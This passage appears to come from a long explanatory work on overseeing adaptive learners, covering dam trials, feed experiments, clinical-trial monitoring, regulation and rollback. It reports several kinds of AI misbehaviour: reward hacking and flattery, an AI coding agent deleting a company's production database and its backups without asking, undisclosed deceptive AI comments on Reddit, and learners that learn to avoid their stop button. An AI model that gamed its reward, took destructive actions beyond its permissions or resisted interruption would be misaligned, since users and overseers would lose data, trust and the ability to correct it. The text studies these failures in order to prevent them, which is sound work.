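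The dam shows how this could happen without anyone lying. Suppose a regulator is about to order permanent high releases, and the owner offers an eight-year trial on the one river instead. The owner makes half as many high releases in those years, and the last count arrives in year 12. Even if high releases raise the number of returning adults by 50 percent, the trial has only a 21 percent chance of detecting it, so the most likely result is inconclusive. The owner can then use that result to argue for another trial.

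Doremus would require a formal analysis, before any program starts, of what managers can expect to learn and how much that knowledge is worth to them. For large programs, outside experts would review the analysis and re-examine it periodically. This process would reveal the dam trial's low statistical power. The regulator should also decide beforehand what happens if the result is unclear. If high releases become permanent in year 12 unless the evidence counts against them, the dam's owner has a reason to want a trial that can produce a clear result.

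### Facebook and the mood of its users

In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long test on the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the test. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out each time the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

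People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The paper presents this as evidence that moods spread through a network without face-to-face contact, though the study measured words, which are an imperfect guide to feelings.

Publication caused an outcry. The paper had treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent, but *Forbes* reported that the policy did not mention research until four months after the test. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the study, on the grounds that Facebook ran it and Cornell's researcher saw only the results. The journal then published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the work, said the company wanted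 to know whether friends' good news made people feel left out and whether bad news drove them away from Facebook. He stressed that the effects were small, but conceded that the benefits may not have justified "all of this anxiety." Facebook later introduced an internal review for sensitive research.

A small average effect does not rule out serious harm to a few people. If the altered feeds had seriously harmed one person in 10,000, that would have been about 30 of the roughly 300,000 people in the two altered groups. The average would hardly have changed, and Facebook was not following up on individuals.

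Facebook's defenders point out that the company was already choosing which posts people saw, and could have made the same change for everyone without any study. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often disapprove of testing two policies against each other even when they would accept either one for everyone. If so, a company can face public anger for measuring what it does. But that finding concerns policies people would accept, and users probably would not have accepted a permanent feed with less good news from their friends. Facebook was testing, among other things, whether such a feed would make them sadder.

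### AI comments on Reddit

Over about four months ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts did not disclose that an AI was writing, which broke the forum's rules. Some claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could appeal to them personally.

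Users of the forum award a mark called a delta to a comment that changes their view. The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. This is alarming if it holds up, but the comparison is not a fair test of argument because some of the AI comments relied on invented personal histories. Part of their success may be due to well-chosen lies.

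The researchers told the moderators about the study only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer called the study morally and legally wrong, and the company threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

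They argued that anyone could already use such models to manipulate people, that society needed to know how well this works outside a laboratory, and that asking permission would have made the test unrealistic. They also said that a person had checked every comment for harmful content before posting. The first two arguments are strong, but the argument about realism is weaker because the researchers could have learned much of the answer in other ways. The moderators noted that OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without posting anything. The researchers could also have recruited volunteers for a discussion group, told them that some participants would at times be AI, and revealed when only afterwards. The discussions would have been less natural, but anyone who confided in a fake survivor of abuse would have agreed to that possibility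 beforehand.

### What to ask before approving a probe

Opening eight reefs required an act of Parliament, while altering several hundred thousand news feeds required no outside approval. The reefs were already under public law, and Facebook could change the feeds with its own software. The difference had little to do with the possible harm. A learner may start thousands of probes a day, and whether a probe needs approval should depend on what it could do to the people or places it affects.

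An approver can start by checking what users have consented to. People who accept a service's terms agree to use the service, but not to let it test ways of changing their mood. People can consent to a test without knowing which treatment they will get, and the experimenters can tell them afterward. With a learner, though, they have to consent to actions that nobody has chosen yet. A user of a walking program might agree to five prompts a day about exercise. If the learner then finds that guilt works better than encouragement, that agreement doesn't cover prompts meant to make the user feel guilty. So the approver should define the range of permitted actions in terms that users understand, and get their consent again before widening it.

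Nobody can get individual consent from everyone who lives along a river or reads a public forum. Someone has to speak for them, and the approver should check that the people affected accept the representative. The Zurich researchers could have asked the forum's moderators. The federal agencies at the Grand Canyon could not have given permission on behalf of the Zuni. Lee would have the parties agree, before any experiment begins, on which questions they want answered. Helping to choose the questions gives them less reason to sabotage the trial and more reason to believe the result.

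The approver also needs to know who bears the risk, who is likely to be hurt most, and whether those people can leave. A fisher who lost access to one Australian reef could go to another, but a Reddit user couldn't avoid AI comments that looked human. At the dam, the 5 million dollars for a high release may come from the owner's profits or from the electricity bills of customers who may never have heard of the trial. Experimenters who would not accept the same risk themselves, or pay for the damage, need a good explanation.

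It also matters who gains from the knowledge. Walters notes that today's users bear the costs of an ecological experiment, while most of the benefit goes to the next generation of managers. He defends this as an obligation like setting land aside for parks. The argument is much weaker if a company keeps the results to itself and uses them to hold people's attention. An approver can require the experimenters to publish their findings, including failures, and to name the decision the result will change.

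An approver should refuse a probe if volunteers or existing records could answer the question nearly as well, if the people at risk can neither find out about it nor escape it, or if no decision depends on the result. Some objections are to the act itself, as when the Zuni opposed killing the trout. Improving the trial's design doesn't resolve such an objection if the trial still includes the act, so the experimenters have to get the information another way or do without it.

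## Monitoring the learner and controlling changes to it

Approval of a learner covers only the version that was reviewed. A month later, the learner may follow a different policy that nobody has reviewed, so an overseer has to monitor the learner as well as the river or the people it acts on.

### Two things to watch

Oversight at the dam means watching both the river and the learner, because either can go wrong while the other looks normal. People monitor the river by counting fish, measuring water temperature and looking for foreign predators. They monitor the learner by checking the data it received, how each update changed its estimates, the probability it gave each possible release and the reward it calculated. If a temperature gauge reads five degrees too low, the learner may choose bad releases for years before the fish counts fall. A disease may also kill the fish while the learner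 works as designed.

The learner's records are available the same day, whereas the fish take four years to return. The records also contain more information than a list of releases. Suppose the learner should make a high release with a probability of one half each spring, but a software error has set the probability to zero. Someone who sees only the releases would need five springs in a row without a high release before luck became an unlikely explanation, since a working learner would have about a 3 percent chance of producing that run. Checking the recorded probability would reveal the error in the first spring.

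### A monitoring framework from clinical trials

In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) describe how to monitor a learner that chooses treatments during a trial. They judge the learner by whether it protects participants and leaves scientists with usable data.

Much of the work comes before the trial. The team chooses a fallback for each way the learner could fail, so that people still get some treatment and the learner doesn't update on corrupted data. It sets limits, such as the minimum and maximum number of prompts each person should receive and the allowed range of action probabilities. It also decides what to save, including the code versions and raw sensor readings used to compute each reward. Engineers can't always reconstruct these later, because an update to a phone's operating system may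 force them to change the code during the trial.

The team then lists everything that could go wrong during the trial, grades each problem and writes automatic checks that send an email when one occurs.

| Grade | What is at risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | People's experience, or the usefulness of the data | Someone gets far too many prompts | Fix it immediately |
| Yellow | The learner's ability to learn or choose actions | Sensor data fail to arrive | Fix it soon |
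| Green | The analysis after the trial | Nobody recorded how engineers repaired a crash | Document it |

A good fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one, because participants still get a reasonable treatment while engineers make repairs. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two exceptions. There may be no obvious fallback, as when the database has failed to save data. Other problems, such as too many prompts over a week, become visible only when it is too late to prevent them. Almost any harm to the fish at the dam would be of this second kind, but would take four years to become visible instead of a week.

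The framework in the 2026 paper also counts only technical failures as yellow problems. It excludes bad starting assumptions and changes in the world that make old data misleading, so a learner could pass every check and still learn the wrong thing.

### The Oralytics trial

Trella's group developed the framework for Oralytics, the toothbrushing program. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles took part between September 2023 and July 2024. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the learner decided whether to send each patient a prompt, a total of 140 decisions per patient. Its reward was a score for brushing, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for sending prompts to people who had recently received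 many. Every Sunday it used everyone's data to update a shared policy.

The automatic checks found seven faults that affected the learner:

| Date | Fault | People affected | What the program did instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Learner couldn't read its database | 1 | Chose prompts by coin flip |
| November 16–17 | Learner offline | 23 | Used schedules saved on phones |
| November 17 | Learner couldn't read its database | 1 | Chose prompts by coin flip |
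| November 25–30 | Data on app use missing | 1 | Left the data out of updates |
| December 15–16 | Data on app use missing | 1 | Left the data out of updates |
| January 24–25, 2024 | Learner offline | 24 | Used schedules saved on phones |
| February 21 | Learner couldn't read its database | 5 | Chose prompts by coin flip |

Staff themselves found another fault early in the trial, when they noticed on a dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learner was working, but the program that passed its decisions to the phones had not waited long enough for them and had sent some people blank schedules. Engineers fixed this the next business day. Trella and colleagues grade the fault green, meaning it needs documenting, although their definition of a red problem includes giving people an unreasonable number of prompts. A grade should reflect how the fault affected participants,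 but this one seems to reflect whose software failed. An overseer should also check what reaches people, because the learner's own records would have looked normal during this fault.

A similar trial, MiWaves, sent prompts to 122 young adults to help them use less cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody passed this on to the learner, which then gave one person the action meant for another. The team fixed the error within a day. Later, the server twice ran short of memory and crashed the learner. The team added a check for low memory, graded it red, and caught another shortage before the trial ended. In both trials, the checks for extreme probabilities and for too many or too few prompts never found a problem. Most faults came from servers, databases and the connections between programs.

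Trella and colleagues also tested whether the Oralytics learner had learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts had no effect in that situation, then compared the simulated learners' estimates with the real ones. The real learner had learned that prompts help in the evening if a person has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts do not help in the morning if a person already brushes well, has had more prompts and opened the app the day before. In a third situation, the estimated benefit rose steadily during the trial, and anyone watching only that graph would probably have believed the benefit was real, but the simulated learners often showed the same rise by chance.

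Many of the trial's prompts came too late, which may have been its biggest weakness, and the technical checks did not catch it. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later reported the problem. Participants had given their usual brushing times before the trial, and the program timed its prompts by those answers throughout. Some people's routines drifted over the ten weeks, while others consistently brushed far from the times they had given. Participants brushed before the prompt in 47.6 percent of the 1,808 half-days that had both a prompt and a brushing session. The checks missed this because the software was working as its designers intended.

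Late prompts can also distort the learner's estimates. If a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing when it arrives before the person brushes and nothing when it arrives after, the estimated benefit in those half-days would average only about 5 seconds. The learner might then stop sending prompts that would have worked if they had arrived before brushing.

Gullapalli and colleagues tested a remedy on the trial's data. Their program keeps updating its estimate of when each person will brush and schedules prompts shortly before then. It put 71 percent of prompt times within the five hours before brushing, compared with 53 percent for the original schedule. An ongoing trial uses this method, and its preliminary results are consistent with this finding.

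Neither of these papers reports whether prompts improved brushing over the whole trial, a question Trella and colleagues left to a separate analysis. Everyone in the trial used the program, so there was no comparison group. A second trial will have a control group that gets ordinary instruction and standard feedback for 19 weeks, according to a registry entry on Veeva. DecenTrialz lists a planned enrollment of 230 people and an end date of September 2027.

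### Redesigning HeartSteps between deployments

In HeartSteps, the walking program, the learner adjusts its policy during a deployment and researchers redesign the learner between deployments. The first deployment, with sedentary adults in the Midwest, had no learner. According to Gazi and colleagues, the program randomly chose whether to send a person an activity suggestion, with odds of 60 to 40. The researchers used step counts from the next half hour to estimate whether suggestions worked.

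The second deployment was for people with mildly high blood pressure, and each of them had their own learner. One person's data were too scarce to show how a suggestion today affects walking later, so the researchers estimated these later effects from the first deployment and built them into the reward. This made learning feasible, but the estimates came from a different group and may have been wrong for the new one.

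Over four deployments, the team has removed suggestions that didn't work, changed the reward, added sensors and moved to new groups of people. A learner that only adjusts its estimates could not have made any of these changes. Researchers usually can't make them during a clinical trial either, because the learner is part of the treatment they are testing.

This division of labor depends on deployments ending soon enough for people to learn from them. After a six-year run, the dam's owner could wait until the tenth year to redesign the learner or redesign it earlier, while most of the results are still missing. Redesigning it early is reasonable to fix an obvious fault, such as a bad gauge, but much riskier to change the reward.

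### Raising the reward without improving the outcome

A learner can sometimes raise its reward without improving the outcome people care about, as GPT-4o could with flattery. This is often called *reward hacking* or gaming. MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use, but its reward measured how much participants engaged with the app and its prompts. The learner could only decide whether to send a prompt, so it had little room for gaming. A learner that wrote its own prompts could raise engagement by making them entertaining, without reducing cannabis use.

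A learner can also raise its reward by changing who is measured. Suppose a walking program has 100 users, half of whom walk 6,000 steps a day and half 2,000, for an average of 4,000. If annoying prompts drive away 25 of the users who walk 2,000 steps, the average rises to 4,667, although nobody is walking more. The designer can prevent this by continuing to count people who leave, for instance by giving them a reward of zero.

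At the dam, even a count of returning adults can be gamed, much like a trap count of young fish. If strong flows swept a tenth of 10,000 adults back below an automatic counter, those fish would pass it again and the counter would record 11,000. The learner can exploit this simply by favoring releases that bring higher counts, even if it has no information about how the counter works.

A rising reward is a warning sign if an independent measure of the same outcome stays flat. The dam's owner could tag some fish to detect double counting, or have biologists count nests upstream. Nobody should add these measures, or any other independent check, to the reward.

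Gaming could also spread between learners, since an AI agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted might start cheating too. Slow outcomes could make the problem worse if the reward uses an early measure, because the cheat would be rewarded at once and the evidence against it would take years to arrive. The learner in Oralytics has no teammates to imitate, but sharing data can have much the same effect. If 12 dams share one policy, a trick that works at one of them can spread to all of them at the next update.

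Keeping a few learners separate would make such a trick easier to spot, because their rewards would diverge from the rest. It may reduce performance only slightly. In simulations of Oralytics, sharing everyone's data raised the average brushing score only from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds. Performance would suffer more at the dams, where each learner gets just one result a year.

### Who may change what

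Johnson and Pine want each group in an adaptive management program to have a distinct role. Stakeholders explain what they value and suggest actions, but they only advise. Scientists build the models, design the monitoring and work out which actions best meet the agreed objectives. They should not recommend a policy, because any recommendation would reflect their own values. Decision makers choose the policy, decide how much risk is acceptable and are accountable for the results.

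This advice comes from long experience rather than data, and Johnson and Pine limit it to formal regulatory programs. They think overlapping roles can be useful where communities and agencies manage a resource together.

A learner makes the roles of engineer and decision maker harder to separate because engineers have to express values as numbers. Setting the value of a returning fish or the minimum probability of a high release is a policy decision, even if it looks technical. Engineers should be able to explain what each setting would do, but the decision maker should choose it.

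Johnson and Pine also describe three levels of learning: adjusting actions, reconsidering objectives and models, and reconsidering the institutions that make the decisions. A learner can handle the first by itself. The other two need people, which suggests the following division:

| Change | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Estimates and action probabilities | The learner, within set limits |
| A one-time override | The operator on duty |
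| Repairs to faulty code | Engineers, under a new version number |
| Reward, inputs, permitted actions and limits | The decision maker, after advice from scientists and stakeholders |
| Who holds these powers | The regulator or legislature |

Overrides should expire, in keeping with Herrmann (2026), *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, which defines an intervention as a temporary change after which the automated process resumes. If an operator cuts a release short during a flood, that override should not change the policy for later springs. The log should also show that a person chose the action, or an analyst will later miscalculate the probability that it would be chosen.

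Even a repair can change a learner's behavior a lot. During MiWaves, engineers found that the learner was getting the time of day wrong. Ghosh and colleagues report that the engineers corrected the code while the study was running, tested it, gave it a new version number and recorded the change. Without that record, analysts would have treated decisions from two different learners as coming from one.

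Such logs rarely record why people made a change. Johnson and Pine therefore recommend a *living decision record*, which staff update in every management cycle. It lists the objectives, models, monitoring methods, actions and outcomes, along with the reasons for any change in the program's design. At the dam, one spring's entry might record that version 3 of the learner gave a high release a probability of 30 percent, that the two models predicted 10,000 and 15,000 adults, and that the owner had raised the minimum probability because the records contained too few high releases. The entry would be useful when the count arrives four years later, because the people who made those choices may have left.

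### Independent monitoring boards

Many clinical trials also have a *data and safety monitoring board*, a group of independent experts who review participants' safety and data quality during the trial. The board can usually see how each treatment group is doing when the researchers can't, and it can recommend changing or ending the trial. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the researchers stopped two of the drugs in 1989 on their board's recommendation.

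Trella and colleagues argue that a trial with a learner needs continuous technical monitoring as well as a board. A board that meets every few months could not have responded to a two-day outage. It is better suited to asking whether the reward still reflects participants' interests, which an automatic check can't determine.

A learner makes it harder to keep interim results confidential. Its action probabilities depend on the results so far, and anyone who sees these probabilities can guess which treatment is ahead. The engineers who check them should therefore not recruit participants or assess their health.

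Boards also depend on outcomes that arrive during the trial. In the arrhythmia trial, enough patients died within months to reveal the danger. A board for the dam would have no adult counts to review for the first four years. It could still examine early measures, compare them with predictions and check that the learner was staying within its limits. But it should not treat a lack of bad results in those years as evidence of safety.

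### Changes approved in advance

A learner could hardly learn if a regulator had to review every update. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan can include updates that the software makes automatically, but the device's intended use should generally stay the same.

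Regulatory approval that covers a range of future versions, instead of a single one, suits a learner. For example, a dam's owner might get approval for any policy that changes a release by no more than 5 percent a year and never raises it above a fixed maximum. Changing the reward or adding a new kind of release would require another review.

Testing is the weak point. Software that reads X-rays can be tested on old images with known diagnoses, so a manufacturer can quickly find out whether a new version is worse. The dam has no records of untried releases, and a trial of each new version would take at least four years. A plan for a slow system therefore can't rely on tests to catch every bad update. It should allow only changes whose worst plausible effects are tolerable, and limit how many the learner can make before results arrive.

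### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has several rules for *high-risk* systems that continue to learn, including AI safety components in the supply of water or electricity and AI medical devices that require outside certification. The rules would cover the dam's learner only if it was a safety component, and a walking program only if it was that kind of medical device.

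Under the original 2024 text of the EU AI Act, most rules for high-risk AI were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Because the dates may have changed, anyone planning a deployment should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

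Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. A learner that makes high releases only in wet springs has such a loop, because it gets no data on their effects in dry ones. An overseer can detect this gap from the log before any data on the fish arrive, but it takes much longer to find out whether the gap has led to bad decisions.

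Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. It distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over longer periods. An operator at the dam could stop a release in real time but would rarely know that day whether it was a mistake. Systemic oversight is more likely to reveal that, so someone needs the time, data and authority to do it.

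The Act also allows changes approved in advance. Article 43 normally requires a new assessment after a major modification, but not for changes that the provider of a learning system specified in the first assessment. As with the FDA's plans, it is hard in a slow system to know beforehand which changes will be safe.

Article 60 sets conditions for testing certain high-risk systems in the real world before they go on the market. The provider needs approval for a test plan and, in most cases, participants' informed consent. A test can last up to six months and may be extended by another six. That would be long enough for each person's 70 days in Oralytics, but a test at the dam would end at least three years before the first count.

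The same article requires that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded". An operator can cancel a release that the learner has proposed, but cannot undo it once the water has left the dam. On a narrow reading, the rule covers only the decision, so the dam's learner could comply by submitting each release for approval. It could not comply if the rule also covers the effects of a decision. The narrow reading seems closer to the wording, but it would allow a test with permanent effects as long as someone had a chance to reject it beforehand.

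The Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents also helps less when harm appears slowly. Providers generally have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but they may not learn for four years that a release harmed the dam's fish. The evidence may be gone by then. Providers and users have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for as long as its purpose requires, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. A company that kept them for only six months could delete the record of a release about three and a half years before the fish came back.

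## Stopping the learner and restoring what it changed

The dam's owner can switch off the learner and end its releases within the hour. That won't bring back fish that earlier releases killed, and the learner may repeat its mistake when someone turns it on again.

### Three layers of rollback

A *rollback* returns something to an earlier state. The owner may need to roll back the learner, the policy that sets the releases, and the river.

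| Layer | What the owner does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Restores saved estimates and takes faulty records out of its training data | Minutes for the estimates, longer to find the records |
| Policy in force | Puts an earlier policy or a simple rule in charge of the gates | Minutes |
| River | Restocks fish, repairs habitat or waits | Years, if recovery is possible at all |

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a hotel's cooling valves that engineers can quickly return to an earlier version by copying a file. The controller is designed to train a new version every night, test it on days left out of training and, if it passes, switch to it between two decisions. The software won't start if a saved version doesn't fit the program, because a learner that restarted from scratch could give meaningless commands while appearing to work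 normally.

The river recovers much more slowly. If the fish run has halved and grows by 50 percent in each four-year generation, it needs two generations, or eight years, to get back to normal. Some effects are permanent, such as anything users did because of GPT-4o's flattering advice before OpenAI withdrew the update.

If engineers restore a learner's old estimates but leave faulty data in its history, the error can return. Suppose a walking program has 1,000 accurate records in which prompts make no difference to step counts. A broken step counter then adds 500 records in which prompts seem to add 30 steps. The average over all 1,500 is 10 steps, so the learner starts sending more prompts. Engineers repair the counter and restore last month's version, in which the estimated benefit is zero. If the learner refits to its whole history every Sunday, as the Oralytics learner did, its estimate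 will return to 10 steps within a week.

Trella and colleagues store malformed records but keep them out of updates. Engineers should label faulty records rather than delete them, since an analyst may need them to work out what the program did to people. This only works if the program saved the data properly. In the Oralytics trial, an engineering fault made the data from 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

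Accurate data can also pass a fault to a new learner, because a learner's decisions affect what data it collects. If a faulty policy never made high releases in dry springs, a new learner trained on its records will have no data on them. The hotel controller's nightly training keeps each new version close to the policy in force. This prevents sudden changes, but after a bad version takes over, the training would pull later versions toward the same mistakes. Engineers would have to reset both the policy in force and the reference policy that training uses.

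Delay also makes the data easier to misread. If the owner returns to normal releases after a bad adult count, the next three counts will still reflect the learner's releases. Anyone who compares each count with that year's release would wrongly blame the normal releases.

### When to stop

A *stopping rule* is a condition, written down in advance, that ends or suspends an experiment. The dam's owner might decide to stop when the adult count falls more than one standard deviation below normal (below about 6,100 fish if 10,000 is typical). Luck alone produces such a count in 16 percent of years. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in eight counts is 1 − 0.841⁸, or 75 percent, so most harmless trials would end early. Requiring two low counts in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to 15 percent.

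The stricter rule takes longer to detect real harm. Suppose the learner's releases have halved the typical count to 5,000, so that each count has a 65 percent chance (p) of falling below 6,100. A rule that stops the learner after one low count then takes an average of 1/p, or about 1.5, years of spawning to trigger. A rule that requires two low counts in a row takes (1 + p)/p², or about 3.9, years. The four-year delay adds to both figures, and the learner continues its releases in the meantime.

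| Stopping rule | Chance of a false alarm in eight counts | Average number of harmful releases before the learner stops |
|---|---|---|
| One low adult count | 75% | 4.5 |
| Two low adult counts in a row | 15% | 6.9 |
| One low autumn count of young fish | 17% | 1.3 |

No rule based on adult counts can stop the learner before it has made four harmful releases, so the owner needs an early indicator, such as the number of young fish in autumn. The last row of the table assumes that this number also halves, that it varies half as much as the adult count because the fish haven't yet been to sea, and that the owner stops the learner when the number falls the same percentage below normal.

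Like any surrogate, the autumn count can miss harm, so the owner should keep the rule about two low adult counts as well. Using both raises the chance of a false alarm to at most 32 percent.

These figures depend on the years being independent. A run of poor years at sea would make two low counts in a row more likely than the table shows. Comparing the river's counts with those of a control river, where the two correlate at 0.8, would cut false alarms based on a single low count from 75 to 37 percent, but it would not make the counts arrive sooner.

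How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what stopping involves. The owner can use a sensitive rule if stopping only means making normal releases for a year while people investigate, but when it means abandoning a 20-million-dollar trial, the people in charge will be tempted to explain away a low count.

### Fallback policies in cooling plants

Something still has to control the gates after the learner stops. Operators of cooling plants have dealt with this problem, because servers keep producing heat even when the AI isn't working.

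*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google DeepMind system that directly controlled the cooling in several Google data centers. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and selected the one expected to use the least energy within safety limits. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. The data center's own control system then checked each instruction against a separate list of limits.

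Other safeguards dealt with failure. The system stayed in constant contact with the plant and monitored itself for violations of the limits. If it detected one, the plant would switch automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators could overrule the AI or exit AI control at any time, and the plant's ordinary rules would take over. Gamble and Gao reported that savings grew from 12 to about 30 percent in nine months, even though the designers had kept the AI within a narrow operating range for safety. They compared its performance with the plant's own past, so other changes may account for some of the gain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may have been a predictive controller, but the safeguards would suit either kind.

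In DeepMind's later trials with Trane, the learner only recommended settings for the existing controls to follow. It handed control back to them whenever it had no safe action.

A sudden handover can do damage. The hotel software keeps each valve command within 10 percentage points of the last one, no matter which controller issued it. With one command every five minutes, a valve takes at least 50 minutes to go from fully open to closed. The dam needs a similar limit, because cutting a high release all at once could strand young fish on the banks.

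### Recent live results

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on the records of a working data center in China. Tests there in 2024 produced the savings of 14 to 21 percent mentioned earlier. The operator let the policy control four of the 11 cooling units in a room at first, then six, then all of them. Ordinary controllers ran the remaining units, so early mistakes could have affected only part of the cooling. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit. It saved energy mainly by slowing the fans, while opening the cold-water valves slightly wider. The reported savings cover only the cooling units in the server rooms and exclude any extra energy used by the chillers that supply the water.

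*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, reports that over a two-month cooling season in a real building, a learner controlled the temperature 68 percent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner for controlling a factory's heating network. It cut operating costs by 18 percent in a 90-day simulation, but in a three-day test on the real network, its costs were about 4 percent higher than under the ordinary control rules. The water fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 degrees Celsius, compared with 1.1 degrees under the rules, though the learner produced slightly less carbon dioxide. The test was short, and the two controllers started from different conditions.

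The factory's fallback restores the ordinary rules if the temperature in a storage tank leaves its permitted range, and the learner resumes once the temperature returns. This guards against dangerous temperatures, but a learner can stay within the range and still perform worse than the rules it replaced, so an overseer also needs a trigger based on comparing their performance. The learner can reasonably resume automatically in a heating network, where sensors soon show whether the problem is over, but at the dam a person should decide when it can restart.

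Since September 2026, an earlier version of the hotel controller has run in *shadow* on 104 units, recording the valve positions it would choose while the existing controls run the valves. There are no savings to report yet. The shadow run has shown that the controller swings between extremes on a type of unit it never trained on. Testing also found a fault that labeled 78 units as under the controller's active command when the software was withholding its commands. An operator who relied on that label during an emergency could be wrong about which system was controlling the units.

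Ali and colleagues plan a live pilot that alternates days between the learner and the ordinary controls. The pilot would measure the savings and give staff regular practice in handing over control. A shadow run at the dam would be less informative, because it would show which releases the learner selects but not how the fish respond to them.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume without asking anyone, and the volume held the company's real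 data. The deletion took nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption.

PocketOS had backups, but they were on the same volume as its database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the startup's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single command erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the agent had credentials with broad permissions. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand.

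Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover PocketOS's data, but it later did. It also broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. PocketOS and its customers had still lost working time. PocketOS couldn't restore the data from its own backups because the command that deleted the database deleted them too.

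A 48-hour delay helps with a deletion that everyone notices at once, but not with a fault that slowly corrupts records. If a company keeps 30 nightly backups and takes 31 days to notice the corruption, every copy may contain it. At the dam, a fault in the learner may first show up in the fish counts four years later, so the owner needs to keep some saved versions for longer than that.

### Learners and the stop button

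A learner that keeps updating can also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the step of going out, the average reward for the outdoor job falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. This happens because the robot counts the shutdowns as part of the job, and it doesn't require any fear of being shut down. Orseau and Armstrong warn that a learner could learn to disable its stop button in the same way.

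Whether interruptions affect the learner's estimates depends on how it updates them. Q-learning adds to each reward the discounted value of the best next action, even if an operator forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the next action actually taken, so its estimates include the effect of interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 per step but leads to a state where people interrupt at least half the time, and an interrupted step gives no reward. The second gives 0.9 per step and never leads to an interruption. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the first action is worth 2 if nobody interrupts but at most 1.75 if people do. The second is worth 1.8, so a learner that counts the interruptions will choose it.

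"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that even after many interruptions, its behavior approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. When an operator forces an action, the modified learner updates as if it had chosen its own next action. The paper also proves a weaker result, about performance averaged over time, for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. It presents this result as a counterexample to the idea that a highly capable agent would inevitably resist being shut down.

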